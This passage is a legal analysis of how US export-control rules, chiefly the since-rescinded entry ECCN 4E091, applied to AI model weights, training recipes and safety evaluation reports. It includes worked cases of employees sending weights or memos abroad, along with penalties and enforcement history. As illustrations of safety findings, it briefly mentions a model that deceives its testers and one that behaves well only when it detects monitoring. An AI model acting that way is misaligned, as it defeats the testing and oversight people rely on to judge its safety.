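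BIS probably did not intend this. The rule on synthetic data makes sense for a student model that inherits much of its teacher's ability, but a classifier that can only label text as safe or unsafe inherits almost none. The technical notes still make no exception for such a classifier. The developer could have avoided the problem by publishing the training data, but would have been reluctant to do so if the data consisted of dangerous answers.

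### EAR99 and the entries for other technology

Material outside ECCN 4E091 could still be subject to the EAR. Most ordinary unpublished training code and recipes would have been EAR99, the category for items not listed in any specific entry. An employee could generally send them to Brazil, India or China without a licence, but would have needed one for comprehensively embargoed destinations such as Cuba, and for certain recipients or uses.

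Some safety information probably falls outside the EAR's definition of technology, which is information necessary for developing, producing, using or maintaining an item. A chip drawing fits that definition, but a statement that a model deceived its testers in 12 of 100 trials probably does not, because it does not help anyone build or run the model.

A document's classification depends on its contents, not its title. The controls on chip technology most obviously affect AI companies that design their own chips. ECCN 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing controlled chips, and ECCN 4E001 does the same for computers that contain them. The General Technology Note limits both to information that is "required" for the controlled item, meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that BIS controls. A circuit layout for an advanced AI chip would meet this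 test, but a complaint that the chips overheated during a training run would not.

Knowledge of how to run the hardware is also less sensitive than knowledge of how to design it. ECCN 4E001 does not cover technology for the "use" of computers in ECCN 4A090, the main entry for computers containing advanced AI chips. An engineer who explains how to divide a training job among thousands of chips is describing their use.

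The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of chip design details more tightly than exports of the training recipe for a frontier model. It required authorisation to send technology for the most powerful chips to any destination. License Exception AIA listed the relevant part of ECCN 4E001 as eligible but not ECCN 3E001, so a developer that wanted to send a chip layout to London had to find another exception, such as ACM, or apply for a licence. It needed neither to send the training recipe. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule again required licences for chips and related technology only for certain groups of countries, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

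Evaluation reports that describe how a model broke into a computer can raise a different problem. A separate paragraph of ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly software designed to evade or defeat a computer's defences and then extract data or run outside instructions. That paragraph might cover a step-by-step account of a new way to build such software, but it clearly does not cover a score on a hacking test.

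A note to the entry exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The EAR define both in terms of communication with those responsible for fixing the problem. An employee who learns that a model has found a flaw in a German company's product can therefore send the company the technical details so that it can fix the flaw. Sending the same details to a journalist in Berlin would not obviously fit either definition, although the employee could give the journalist an account that left out the method.

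Biological evaluations need similar care because a model asked for dangerous instructions may give some that are correct and unpublished. ECCN 1E001 covers technology for producing certain listed pathogens and toxins, whether a scientist or an AI model wrote it. Exporting the full answer may therefore require a licence, but exporting the score and a description of the topic does not.

### What the sender knows about the recipient

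Part 744 of the EAR can require a licence for material that could otherwise be exported without one, including EAR99 technology. These rules existed before ECCN 4E091 and remained after its removal. Most depend on what the sender knows about the intended use.

- Section 744.4 applies if the sender knows that the item will go into making or using chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world. Sections 744.2 and 744.3 deal with nuclear weapons and missiles.
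- Section 744.22 applies to military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The users are intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces.
- Section 744.6 restricts what US persons do, even when no item subject to the EAR changes hands.

The broad definition of knowledge that applies to passwords and keys also applies here, but it does not include a general awareness that almost any information about AI could someday help a military. An employee who sends a training recipe to a university in Vietnam does not know of a weapons use merely because the university has a chemistry department, but does if the university says it wants the recipe to train a model for designing nerve agents.

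Section 744.6 bars US persons from performing a contract, service or job without a licence if they know that it "may assist or benefit" one of these weapons or military-intelligence activities. This could cover advice based entirely on public papers. For this section, US persons also include anyone in the United States. A Brazilian intern in Seattle who counted as a foreign person when the developer gave them weights therefore counts as a US person when advising someone else.

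BIS has applied these rules to AI directly. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes guidance that BIS issued when it announced the rescission. In one guidance document, BIS warned that helping to train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed destinations could require a licence under part 744 if the provider knew that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered computing services as well as chip shipments.

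The Entity List, also in part 744, names foreign companies, universities and other organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. For many of them, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR. Sending an unpublished training recipe to a listed Chinese university may therefore require a licence, even if the sender believes the research is harmless.

The new end-use control of November 2026, section 744.24, follows the same approach. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips and associated software and technology if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed destinations or Macau. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. The control covers technology associated with the chips and does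 not make an ordinary description of a model a controlled item.

### The mention of "proprietary techniques"

The AI Diffusion Rule protected training know-how in one place. Paragraph 14 of the data-centre guidelines required operators to treat advanced model weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly sensitive information. Operators had to give both the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, a US government standard. That rating means that losing any of the three could have a severe or catastrophic effect.

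This security condition applied to operators of validated data centres and of other facilities that stored covered weights under License Exception AIA. It did not require anyone to obtain a licence before discussing a training technique. An engineer in California who explained a technique to a friend in Warsaw might have broken a confidentiality agreement, but paragraph 14 placed no duty on the engineer personally.

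BIS did not define "proprietary techniques" or "advanced AI training" in the guidelines. An operator that rented servers to a hundred customers would have struggled to tell which of their files described such techniques, so it might have had to protect every file at the same level. The exemption for intentional publication covered "model weights, data, or code" but did not mention techniques. This omission probably made no difference to a company that wanted to publish a paper, because a technique anyone can read about is hard to call proprietary.

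The condition fits poorly with ECCN 4E091. An operator had to guard a training recipe in Dublin as closely as the weights, while the developer could email the same recipe to Dublin, or to a company in Brazil, without a licence under that entry. A practical argument for the difference is that an operator can secure a file much more easily than BIS can license every conversation between engineers. But the condition could do little to stop know-how from spreading when its owner was free to send it almost anywhere.

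### Describing a safety problem to someone abroad

ECCN 4E091 would have had almost no effect on an employee who told someone abroad about a safety problem without sending weights. If an engineer in Seattle had told a researcher in Warsaw that a covered model behaved well in tests but badly when there was no sign of monitoring, the entry would not have required a licence or License Exception AIA, whatever the researcher's nationality or employer. The same would have been true if the engineer had told a regulator in Brussels or a journalist in São Paulo.

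The engineer could usually have added evidence, such as test scores, transcripts, the training method and the amount of computation used, without changing the answer. Some of this might have been EAR99 technology, which could ordinarily go to Poland, Belgium or Brazil without a licence. The engineer would still have had to leave out any unusual material controlled under other entries, such as a chip layout or working instructions for producing a pathogen.

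Raw logs carry more risk than a written account, because the employee may not know everything in them. A debugging log may contain some of the model's weights. It may also contain decryption keys, network access codes and passwords, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the definitions part of the EAR, calls "access information". Sending a working key to covered weights could have needed the same kind of authorisation as sending the weights. An employee who overlooked a password in a 10,000-line log would probably have lacked the knowledge this rule requires, but removing keys and weight values before sending the log would have avoided the question.

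## Worked cases: employees sharing weights or documents abroad

All eight cases below involve the same US developer and the same closed model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 does not exclude the model's weights from control, because the best published model is weaker and would take fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations to match. The answers apply the rule as if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had enforced it as written from 15 May 2025, which it never did.

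| Case | Licence needed? | Provision that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A Chinese colleague with a permanent job gets access in San Francisco | No | Section 742.6(a)(13) |
| 2. A short-term visiting researcher gets the same access | Usually | Section 734.20(d)(2) |
| 3. An engineer takes the weights to Toronto on a laptop | Yes, unless the file stays encrypted | Section 740.27(a)(3) |
| 4. An employee sends a checkpoint to the UK AI Security Institute | No, if the storage is secure enough | Section 740.27(a)(3) |
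| 5. An employee sends it to a researcher in Switzerland or India | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse | Sections 740.27(a)(3) and 742.6(b)(14) |
| 6. An employee sends the weights to a journalist in Germany | Yes | Section 740.27(a)(3) |
| 7. The journalist gets evaluation results and memos | No, with rare exceptions | Heading of ECCN 4E091 |
| 8. An employee posts the weights publicly | Unsettled | Section 734.7(a) |

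### Case 1: a Chinese colleague in San Francisco

If the colleague is on a work visa, giving them access is a deemed export to China. But they have a permanent job at an American company, so the exemption in section 742.6(a)(13), which AGORA reproduces, lets the engineer give them access without a licence.

The exemption no longer applies if the colleague logs in during a family visit to Shanghai and downloads the weights, because it covers only deemed exports and this is an ordinary export to China. License Exception AIA does not apply either, because it excludes recipients in arms-embargoed destinations. The engineer therefore needs to know the colleague's location and contract type before granting remote access.

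### Case 2: a visiting researcher

A researcher who visits for three months does not meet the definition of a permanent regular employee in section 734.20(d)(2). If the visitor is a foreign person, the developer will usually need a licence to give them the weights.

A professor with a permanent post at a Canadian university might qualify for the exemption through the university, but a professor from Delhi could not, because India is not a listed destination. The developer would have to apply, and the application would probably face a presumption of denial. (Section 742.6(b)(14) depends on where the end user has its headquarters, which an individual does not have, but BIS would probably have looked at the professor's university.)

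The exemption depends on the employment contract, which is at best a rough guide to risk. A developer needs authorisation to share weights with a Japanese student on a summer placement, but not with a Chinese engineer on an open-ended contract. The developer could still let the student send the model questions, or have an employee run experiments on the weights and share the results, because neither would give the student any of the weights.

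### Case 3: a laptop in Toronto

Taking unencrypted weights to Toronto is an export to Canada under section 734.13(a)(1), and the employee exemption does not cover it.

The engineer needs a licence because storage on a laptop in a hotel room does not qualify for License Exception AIA. Section 740.27(a)(3) requires storage in a facility that meets the rule's security conditions. The recipient and destination are not the obstacle, since the recipient is the developer, which is headquartered in the United States, and Canada is not an arms-embargoed destination.

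An engineer who travelled in the summer of 2025 could apparently have relied on the exception, because companies did not have to meet the storage conditions until 15 January 2026.

The engineer could also keep the file properly encrypted throughout the trip, as section 734.18(a)(5) allows, but then could not run the model in Toronto. An engineer who needs to use the model there would do better to leave the weights on a server in California and log in with an account that cannot download them.

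### Case 4: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models. Sending it a checkpoint is an export to the United Kingdom if the developer saved the checkpoint after training had passed 10^26 operations.

The institute meets the first two conditions of License Exception AIA because it is headquartered and located in a listed destination. The exception refers to "entities", which seems to include government bodies. The same rule created License Exception ACM for chip manufacturing and limited it to private-sector end users, which suggests that BIS would have explicitly excluded governments from AIA if it had intended to.

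Storage is harder because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble, exporters could not use the exception unless they ensured that the end user had the required security measures. A British government data centre could be very secure but lack the required certification from a FedRAMP-recognised assessor. An employee who only assumed that a government security institute had adequate security would not have met the condition.

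If the institute's facility qualifies, the employee can send the checkpoint without a licence. The institute's permanent staff can then open it in London whatever their nationality, because the employee exemption also covers deemed reexports. If the facility does not qualify, the developer can apply for a licence, and according to the preamble there is a presumption of approval. The developer could also avoid the licensing question by letting the institute test the model through an API.

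The exception does not depend on the employer's consent. An employee who sends the checkpoint against the company's wishes can meet all the exception's conditions, but the company could still take legal action against them.

### Case 5: a researcher in Switzerland or India

An employee needs a licence to send the same checkpoint to a university researcher in Zurich or Bangalore. Neither Switzerland nor India is a listed destination, so neither university can receive weights under License Exception AIA, however secure its computers are. Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS reviews the licence application with a presumption of denial.

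Whether the exception applies can depend on the researcher's employer, even when the city, the researcher's training and the plans for the model are the same. It applies if the Zurich researcher works for an American company that keeps the checkpoint in a qualifying data centre.

The provision on submissions to researchers, section 734.7(a)(5)(ii), does not help the employee, because the developer has no plan to publish the model.

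### Case 6: weights for a journalist in Germany

An employee believes that the model is dangerous and that the company is hiding the danger. The employee sends the weights to a journalist at a newspaper in Hamburg.

Germany is a listed destination, and a newspaper with its headquarters there meets the first two conditions of License Exception AIA. A newsroom would not meet the storage condition, so from 15 January 2026 the employee needed a licence. Before that date the exception apparently covered sharing with the newspaper, but it is doubtful that it covered sharing with a freelance journalist, because it applies to entities with a headquarters.

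The employee's best argument is that section 734.7 (eCFR) allows submissions for publication to newspaper "editors," and that a reporter counts as one. The argument fails here because the employee wants the newspaper to publish a story about the model but keep the weights secret.

The argument that the employee needs a licence is stronger if the employee wants the newspaper to release the weights. In two answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), BIS says that a scientist needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign publisher, but that the result would be different if the scientist's employer had restricted publication. An AI company that keeps its weights closed has restricted their publication. These answers concern research papers and predate the current wording of the regulations, but they suggest that an employee could not override the company's decision by finding a newspaper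 willing to publish the weights.

The employee's reasons don't affect whether a licence is needed. The journalist could also break the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* concerns old shipments to Libya, but it restates a general rule that nobody, "including a non-U.S. Third Party", may store or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A journalist in Hamburg who kept the weights after learning that the employee had no licence would break that rule. Passing them to an expert in Berlin would be an in-country transfer, and sending them to one in Zurich would be a reexport. It is unclear whether US authorities could do much about a journalist in Germany.

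### Case 7: evaluation results and memos

The same employee sends the journalist test scores, transcripts and internal memos about the danger, but no weights. None of these materials are parameters under ECCN 4E091, so the employee can ordinarily send them to Germany without a licence, regardless of the newsroom's security.

The employee still has to check the documents for passwords and for material controlled under other entries, such as chip designs. A memo complaining that managers ignored a failed test raises no such problem.

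### Case 8: posting the weights publicly

The developer could post the weights without a licence, but the regulations do not make clear whether it counts as publication when this employee posts them without permission.

The wording of section 734.7(a) favours the employee, but the purpose of ECCN 4E091 and the 2001 answer about employers who restrict publication support the opposite conclusion. A prosecutor would have had difficulty showing that the employee knew the posting was illegal, because the regulations do not settle whether it was.

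What the employee did before the weights were published could still be a violation. If the employee sends the file to a friend in Bangalore, who then uploads it, sending it is an export to India made while the weights are still secret. Part 764 of the EAR, which covers violations and penalties, also prohibits actions intended to evade the regulations. An employee who posted the weights for ten minutes so that one foreign company could download them would be an obvious target for that provision.

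If export law is read in the employee's favour, it would punish sending the weights to one journalist but not giving them to everyone, including the terrorist organisations that BIS had in mind. BIS's reasons for exempting open models apply poorly to a leak, because nobody has weighed the benefits and risks of releasing that model.

### Employee or employer

Part 764 applies to any "person", including companies and individuals. Section 764.2(a) prohibits conduct contrary to the EAR and does not mention knowledge or intent. An engineer who flies to Toronto with unencrypted weights, believing that Canada is exempt, has still violated the section.

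The employer's liability depends on its part in the transfer. If a manager sent the engineer to Toronto to demonstrate the model, both the company and the engineer exported it. US law generally holds a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee who secretly sends weights to a journalist is acting against the company, so the case against the employer is much weaker.

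BIS has previously charged a company and an individual over the same exports. Visual Compliance's *In the Matters of Trilogy International Associates, Inc., William Michael Johnson* (2018) describes how BIS accused Trilogy of making three unlicensed exports of controlled items to Russia, and accused Johnson, the company's president, of causing, aiding or abetting each one. A person who arranges an export on a company's behalf can therefore be charged along with the company.

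An employer can also be at fault for failing to stop a transfer. Section 764.2(b) lists "permit" and "approve" among the forbidden acts. A security manager who saw an unlicensed upload to India in progress and let it finish could fall under it. It is harder to say that a company "permitted" an upload it knew nothing about, even if its security was poor. However, BIS does penalise companies for failing to prevent transfers. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers within a foreign country to companies on the Entity List.

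Under section 764.5, BIS treats a company's voluntary disclosure of a violation as a mitigating factor when it decides on a penalty, and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating one. For significant violations, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible and provide a full account within 180 days. Disclosure counts as mitigating only if BIS receives it before the government has learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry. BIS can still refer a disclosed case to the Justice Department.

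If an employee reports a colleague's unlicensed export to BIS without senior management's authorisation, the report may help the investigation, but the company cannot later claim credit for it as its own disclosure.

### What counts as knowledge

An ordinary unlicensed export can be a civil violation even if the person acted without knowledge, but several other provisions, including those on passwords and on dealing with illegally exported items, require knowledge. A criminal violation requires wilfulness, which US courts generally take to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation prohibited it.

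Section 772.1 defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and investigators can infer it from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco gives a permanent Chinese colleague access to the weights, as in case 1, and the colleague later takes a copy to Beijing. Neither the colleague's nationality nor an ordinary trip home shows that the engineer knew of the plan. If the colleague had asked how to get a 2-terabyte drive through airport security and mentioned a new job at a Beijing laboratory, the engineer would have been aware of a high probability that the colleague would take the weights there. Replying "I don't want to know" would make the engineer's position worse, because it is evidence of deliberate avoidance.

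A warning can establish that someone knew of a violation. The law firm GW Thompson Law describes the case of Unisol, which sold thermal imaging cameras to buyers in Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the required licences. Unisol had ignored a warning about the cameras' control status, and BIS charged it under section 764.2(e) with acting with knowledge of a violation. An AI company's employee who sent model weights abroad after the compliance team emailed them "these weights are 4E091, do not send them abroad" would be in a similar position.

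An employee with good intentions can still break export law knowingly and wilfully. The employee who contacts the Hamburg journalist may sincerely believe the public is in danger and still know that sending the weights is illegal. That motive could affect whether prosecutors bring a case and what sentence a judge imposes, but it is not a defence under export law.

### Helping with someone else's export

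A person can violate the EAR without sending anything. Section 764.2(b) prohibits acts such as causing, aiding, counselling or procuring a violation. Other paragraphs cover attempts, solicitation and conspiracy, and section 764.2(e) covers people who store, transport, finance or forward an item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

Here is how these provisions might apply if an engineer plans to send the weights to India without a licence.

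| Person | What they do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Copies the weights to a drive, knowing the plan | Violation |
| Manager | Approves the transfer, knowing that it needs a licence | Violation |
| Friend in Bangalore | Asks the engineer to send the weights | Solicitation |
| Network engineer | Opens a connection for what looks like a routine backup | Probably no violation |
| Co-worker | Overhears the plan and says nothing | No violation on these facts |

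The network engineer could still be liable, because section 764.2(b), like section 764.2(a), does not explicitly require knowledge. Words such as "aid" and "abet" usually imply that requirement, but "cause" does not necessarily. In theory, BIS could pursue a person who innocently caused an illegal export, though it would have little reason to.

The co-worker has no general duty to report. Section 764.4 explains where to report violations and specifies that it does not create a reporting requirement whose breach would be a violation. The result would be different for a co-worker whose job was to approve transfers and who let this one through.

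An employee can also aid a violation by sharing information that isn't itself controlled. A memo describing weaknesses in the company's network contains no parameters, so an employee could generally send it to a journalist without a licence under ECCN 4E091. Sending the same memo to a hacker to help them copy the weights abroad would aid a violation, because the sender knows how the hacker will use it.

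A failed transfer can also be a violation. If the company's security system blocks an upload before any data leaves the country, the employee has still attempted an export. An employee who then lies to federal investigators about the file's contents commits a further violation, because section 764.2(g) prohibits false statements to BIS and other US agencies during an investigation.

### Maximum penalties

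Under U.S. Code title 50, section 4819, an individual who acts wilfully faces a maximum criminal penalty of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. A company faces the same maximum fine. The provision also covers wilful attempts and conspiracies, as well as aiding and abetting.

The statute caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department adjusts the fixed amount for inflation and raised it from $364,992 to $374,474 on 15 January 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2025). The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026), so the amount remains $374,474.

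| Type of penalty | State of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | None for an ordinary unlicensed export | $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater |
| Criminal, company | Wilful | $1 million fine |
| Criminal, individual | Wilful | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |

These maximums apply per violation, so an employee who sent three checkpoints to India on three days could face civil penalties of up to $1,123,422, even if the transactions had no monetary value.

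For large sales, the limit based on transaction value matters much more. Free Press Journal quotes BIS official David Peters describing a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment as a statutory maximum, which implies transactions worth about $126 million. Peters still called the current civil maximum insufficient.

It is hard to put a value on weights that an employee gives away. The price is zero, which would leave the fixed maximum of $374,474. BIS could argue for the cost of training instead. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at top speed, and runs at 40% of it, would need this long to train the model:

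2 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 1.39 × 10^8 chip-hours

At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, training would cost about $278 million, and twice that is $556 million. The statute refers to the value of the transaction, not the item, which favours the employee. BIS also could not expect to collect half a billion dollars from an engineer.

For an individual, losing export privileges could hurt more than a fine. Under section 764.3(a)(2), BIS can issue an order that restricts a person's access to items subject to the EAR. Unpublished AI code and chip designs are usually subject to the EAR, so an engineer under a broad order might struggle to keep working in the industry. A company could lose export privileges too, and agencies such as the Defense Department could suspend it from government contracts.

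### Reporting a danger

The AI Diffusion Rule had no exemption for people who send weights abroad to report a danger. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies to ECCN 4E001, not ECCN 4E091. Section 764.4 lets people report export violations, but a model that deceives its testers does not violate export law.

Inside the United States, the employee in case 6 could lawfully have given the weights to a US official who is an American citizen. That transfer is not an export, so ECCN 4E091 does not restrict it. The employee could also have sent the weights to the UK AI Security Institute under License Exception AIA if the institute's storage qualified. Neither route helps an employee who distrusts governments or thinks only publicity will make the company act.

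Export law is also separate from the employee's duties to the company. In any of the eight cases, even those that need no licence, sharing material without the company's permission may breach a confidentiality agreement or violate trade-secret law. If a licence is required, the company's permission does not replace it.

### Moving weights and disclosing information

In cases 6 and 7, the same employee sends material to the same journalist for the same reason. Sending the weights requires a licence because a newsroom is not a secure data centre. No licence is needed for the documents, and ECCN 4E091 would not have required one if the journalist had been in Zurich or Delhi. The employee could therefore tell almost anyone abroad that the model was dangerous without a licence.

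The journalist would have more trouble checking the claim. If the behaviour appears in the public version of the model, anyone with access to the app or API can try to reproduce it. If the company has changed that version or never released the model, outsiders may have only the employee's documents and the company's denial. Someone with the weights, and the code and hardware to run them, could settle the dispute. ECCN 4E091 would have kept the weights from most independent researchers outside the listed destinations, and researchers within those destinations would still have needed a qualifying data centre or a licence.

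## Which text applied when: from non-enforcement to removal

The eight worked cases assume that BIS enforced the rule from 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department had announced two days earlier that it would not. For the next 553 days, the regulations contained an unenforced licence requirement for weights, so the answer for a real transfer depends on its date.

| Date of the transfer | Was ECCN 4E091 in the regulations? | Position |
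|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | No | No specific control on weights |
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Yes | Exporters did not have to comply yet |
| 15 May 2025 to 14 January 2026 | Yes | Licence or exception required on paper, but Commerce did not enforce this |
| 15 January to 18 November 2026 | Yes | The same, and License Exception AIA now also required secure storage |
| From 19 November 2026 | No | No specific control on weights |

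### The first four months

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and the Federal Register published it two days later. But according to GAO, most provisions had a compliance date of 15 May 2025, and some had until 15 January 2026. An employee who emailed covered weights to Bangalore in March 2025 did not need a licence under ECCN 4E091, even though the entry was already on the Commerce Control List.

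Because of the delay, the administration that wrote the rule could never enforce its control on weights. President Trump took office on 20 January, five days after publication.

### The press release of May 2025

Commerce released its announcement in two versions. It wrote in the PDF, dated 12 May, that it had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, and on the web page of 13 May that it had "announced" one. GAO called the difference subtle, but a reader of the web page could easily have concluded that the rule was gone. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process, as a careful reader of the PDF would have seen. It planned to publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule and to issue a replacement at some later time.

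Both versions said that Commerce had told its officials not to enforce the rule. Commerce called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last complaint is mainly about the chip quotas. None of these reasons addressed the specific risk BIS had cited for controlling weights, that one stolen copy could spread anywhere.

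BIS issued three guidance documents with the release. One warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which BIS thought were probably made in breach of US export controls. Another described warning signs that a buyer might divert American chips. The third was the policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which contained the warning about knowingly helping companies in arms-embargoed destinations to train models for weapons or military intelligence. Three kinds of help could require a licence: exporting advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider for such training, starting to use chips already abroad for such training, and providing any other support for it as a US person. The policy statement dealt with training and did not restrict the transfer of finished weights, and Commerce gave up its control on such transfers that same week.

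### Why the press release did not repeal the rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, repealing a rule counts as rulemaking. To remove ECCN 4E091, BIS had to publish a document in the Federal Register that amended the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency can announce its plans in a press release, but that does not change the text of the regulations.

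BIS could have done this quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it skip the usual requirement to propose a change and invite comments first. In November 2025, it used this power to publish a one-year suspension of another unpopular rule, which extended restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then postponed the rule again, from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Companies that exported model weights in the same period can point only to a press release, whereas those dealing with the affiliates can point to a published document that suspended the requirement.

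In April 2026, GAO found that the online edition of the regulations still contained the licence requirement for model weights, the list of favoured destinations and the red flag for cloud providers.

Leaving the text in place also caused confusion about chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten some older chip controls and turned some earlier BIS guidance into regulation. Morrison Foerster notes that when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, companies could not be sure which of those provisions were still valid. One example was the November 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips going to third-country subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS did not confirm that this requirement still applied until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

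This problem did not arise for weights, because no earlier control had covered them. If an exporter ignored ECCN 4E091, the ordinary law for unlisted items still applied.

Commerce tried to replace the rule sooner. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Draft rules have no legal effect during this review, so the attempt changed nothing for exporters.

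### The dispute over whether the announcement was a rule

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, which audits and investigates the government for Congress, whether the Congressional Review Act applied to the rescission. Under that Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures for rejecting the rule. If Commerce's announcement was a rule, Commerce should have sent it to Congress first.

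Commerce gave its views on 30 January 2026, and GAO issued its decision (B-337935) on 12 May. GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. But it held that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

| Commerce's argument | GAO's answer |
|---|---|
| The release only began a rulemaking process | True of the rescission, but the order to stop enforcement was complete when Commerce announced it |
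| Under a federal appeals court's test, an action is final only if it ends the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences | The test determines when someone can sue an agency, not which rules Congress can review |
| The release only told the public how Commerce would use its enforcement discretion | It was a blanket policy for everyone, with no draft, comment period or other step still to come |
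| GAO had earlier exempted similar enforcement policies | Those policies did not change anyone's underlying rights or obligations |

Commerce's last and best argument was based on the Congressional Review Act's exemption for rules about an agency's own procedures. The exemption applies only if the rules do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce relied on two earlier decisions in which GAO had applied it. In 2018, GAO exempted a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, because it only changed how prosecutors used existing law. In 2023, it exempted the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico while they waited for hearings, because the law on whether they could stay had not changed.

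GAO also discussed a 2024 decision on student loans. The Education Department had announced that for twelve months it would not report borrowers who missed payments or treat them as in default. Payments were still due, interest kept accruing, and the usual penalties would return after the year. GAO considered this a temporary change in enforcement. Commerce's policy, by contrast, had no end date, and GAO wrote that Commerce was acting as though the rule were already gone.

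GAO thought a January 2026 decision was a closer match. In that case, the National Credit Union Administration had told some credit unions in a press statement that they no longer had to report overdraft fee income. GAO held that this changed the credit unions' obligations. It reasoned that Commerce had likewise removed the need to obtain licences, meet the conditions of licence exceptions and check for red flags.

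The comparison is imperfect because the credit union regulator withdrew its reporting requirement, while the licence requirement for weights was still in the regulations, as GAO acknowledged. On a strict view, exporters had the same obligations on 14 May 2025 as on 12 May. GAO's practical argument is stronger. Commerce had written that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the policy has no substantial effect on outsiders.

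The decision could not force the agency to enforce the rule, and the Congressional Review Act largely keeps courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with the Act. Congress could have voted to reject the non-enforcement policy, but the resolution would have needed the president's signature or a veto override. For exporters, the most important part of the decision was GAO's statement that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, because after 12 May 2026 a company with export lawyers could hardly claim it thought the rule had been repealed.

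### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, exactly a year after Senator Warren's request. In the press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own regulations.

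Most of the new rule concerns access to chips, through the end-use control on data centres in section 744.24 and the licence requirement for Brazil and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The new controls mostly use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's term.

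The Bureau of Industry and Security gives little explanation for the rescission in its summary of the rule. It writes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the new text formalises what the bureau announced in May 2025. It gives no separate reason for removing the control on weights.

BIS still thought advanced models were dangerous. It justified the new chip controls by listing what adversaries could do with such models, including developing weapons of mass destruction, conducting cyber-espionage, stealing algorithms and spreading disinformation. BIS had cited several of these dangers in 2025 when it decided to control weights. In 2026, it tried to address them by restricting the computing power needed to train and run a model, without restricting the finished model.

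*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists the deleted provisions. The following ones affected model weights.

| Provision removed | What it had done |
|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Listed the weights as a controlled item |
| The requirement for weights in section 742.6 | Required a licence for every destination |
| Section 734.9(l) | Extended US jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips |
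| License Exception AIA, section 740.27 | Allowed many exports without an individual licence |
| Supplement no. 5 to part 740 | Named the listed destinations |
| Red flag 28 | Told cloud providers to ask about customers' export plans |
| The definition of "model weights" in section 772.1 | Defined the term for the rest of the EAR |

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, neither of which controls weights: License Exception ACM, which supports chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of section 734.9(h), the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Gayed's statement that BIS rescinded the entire rule is therefore slightly too broad.

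The new rule is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force before taking comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. BIS would have to publish another rule to restore ECCN 4E091.

### Exports in the gap

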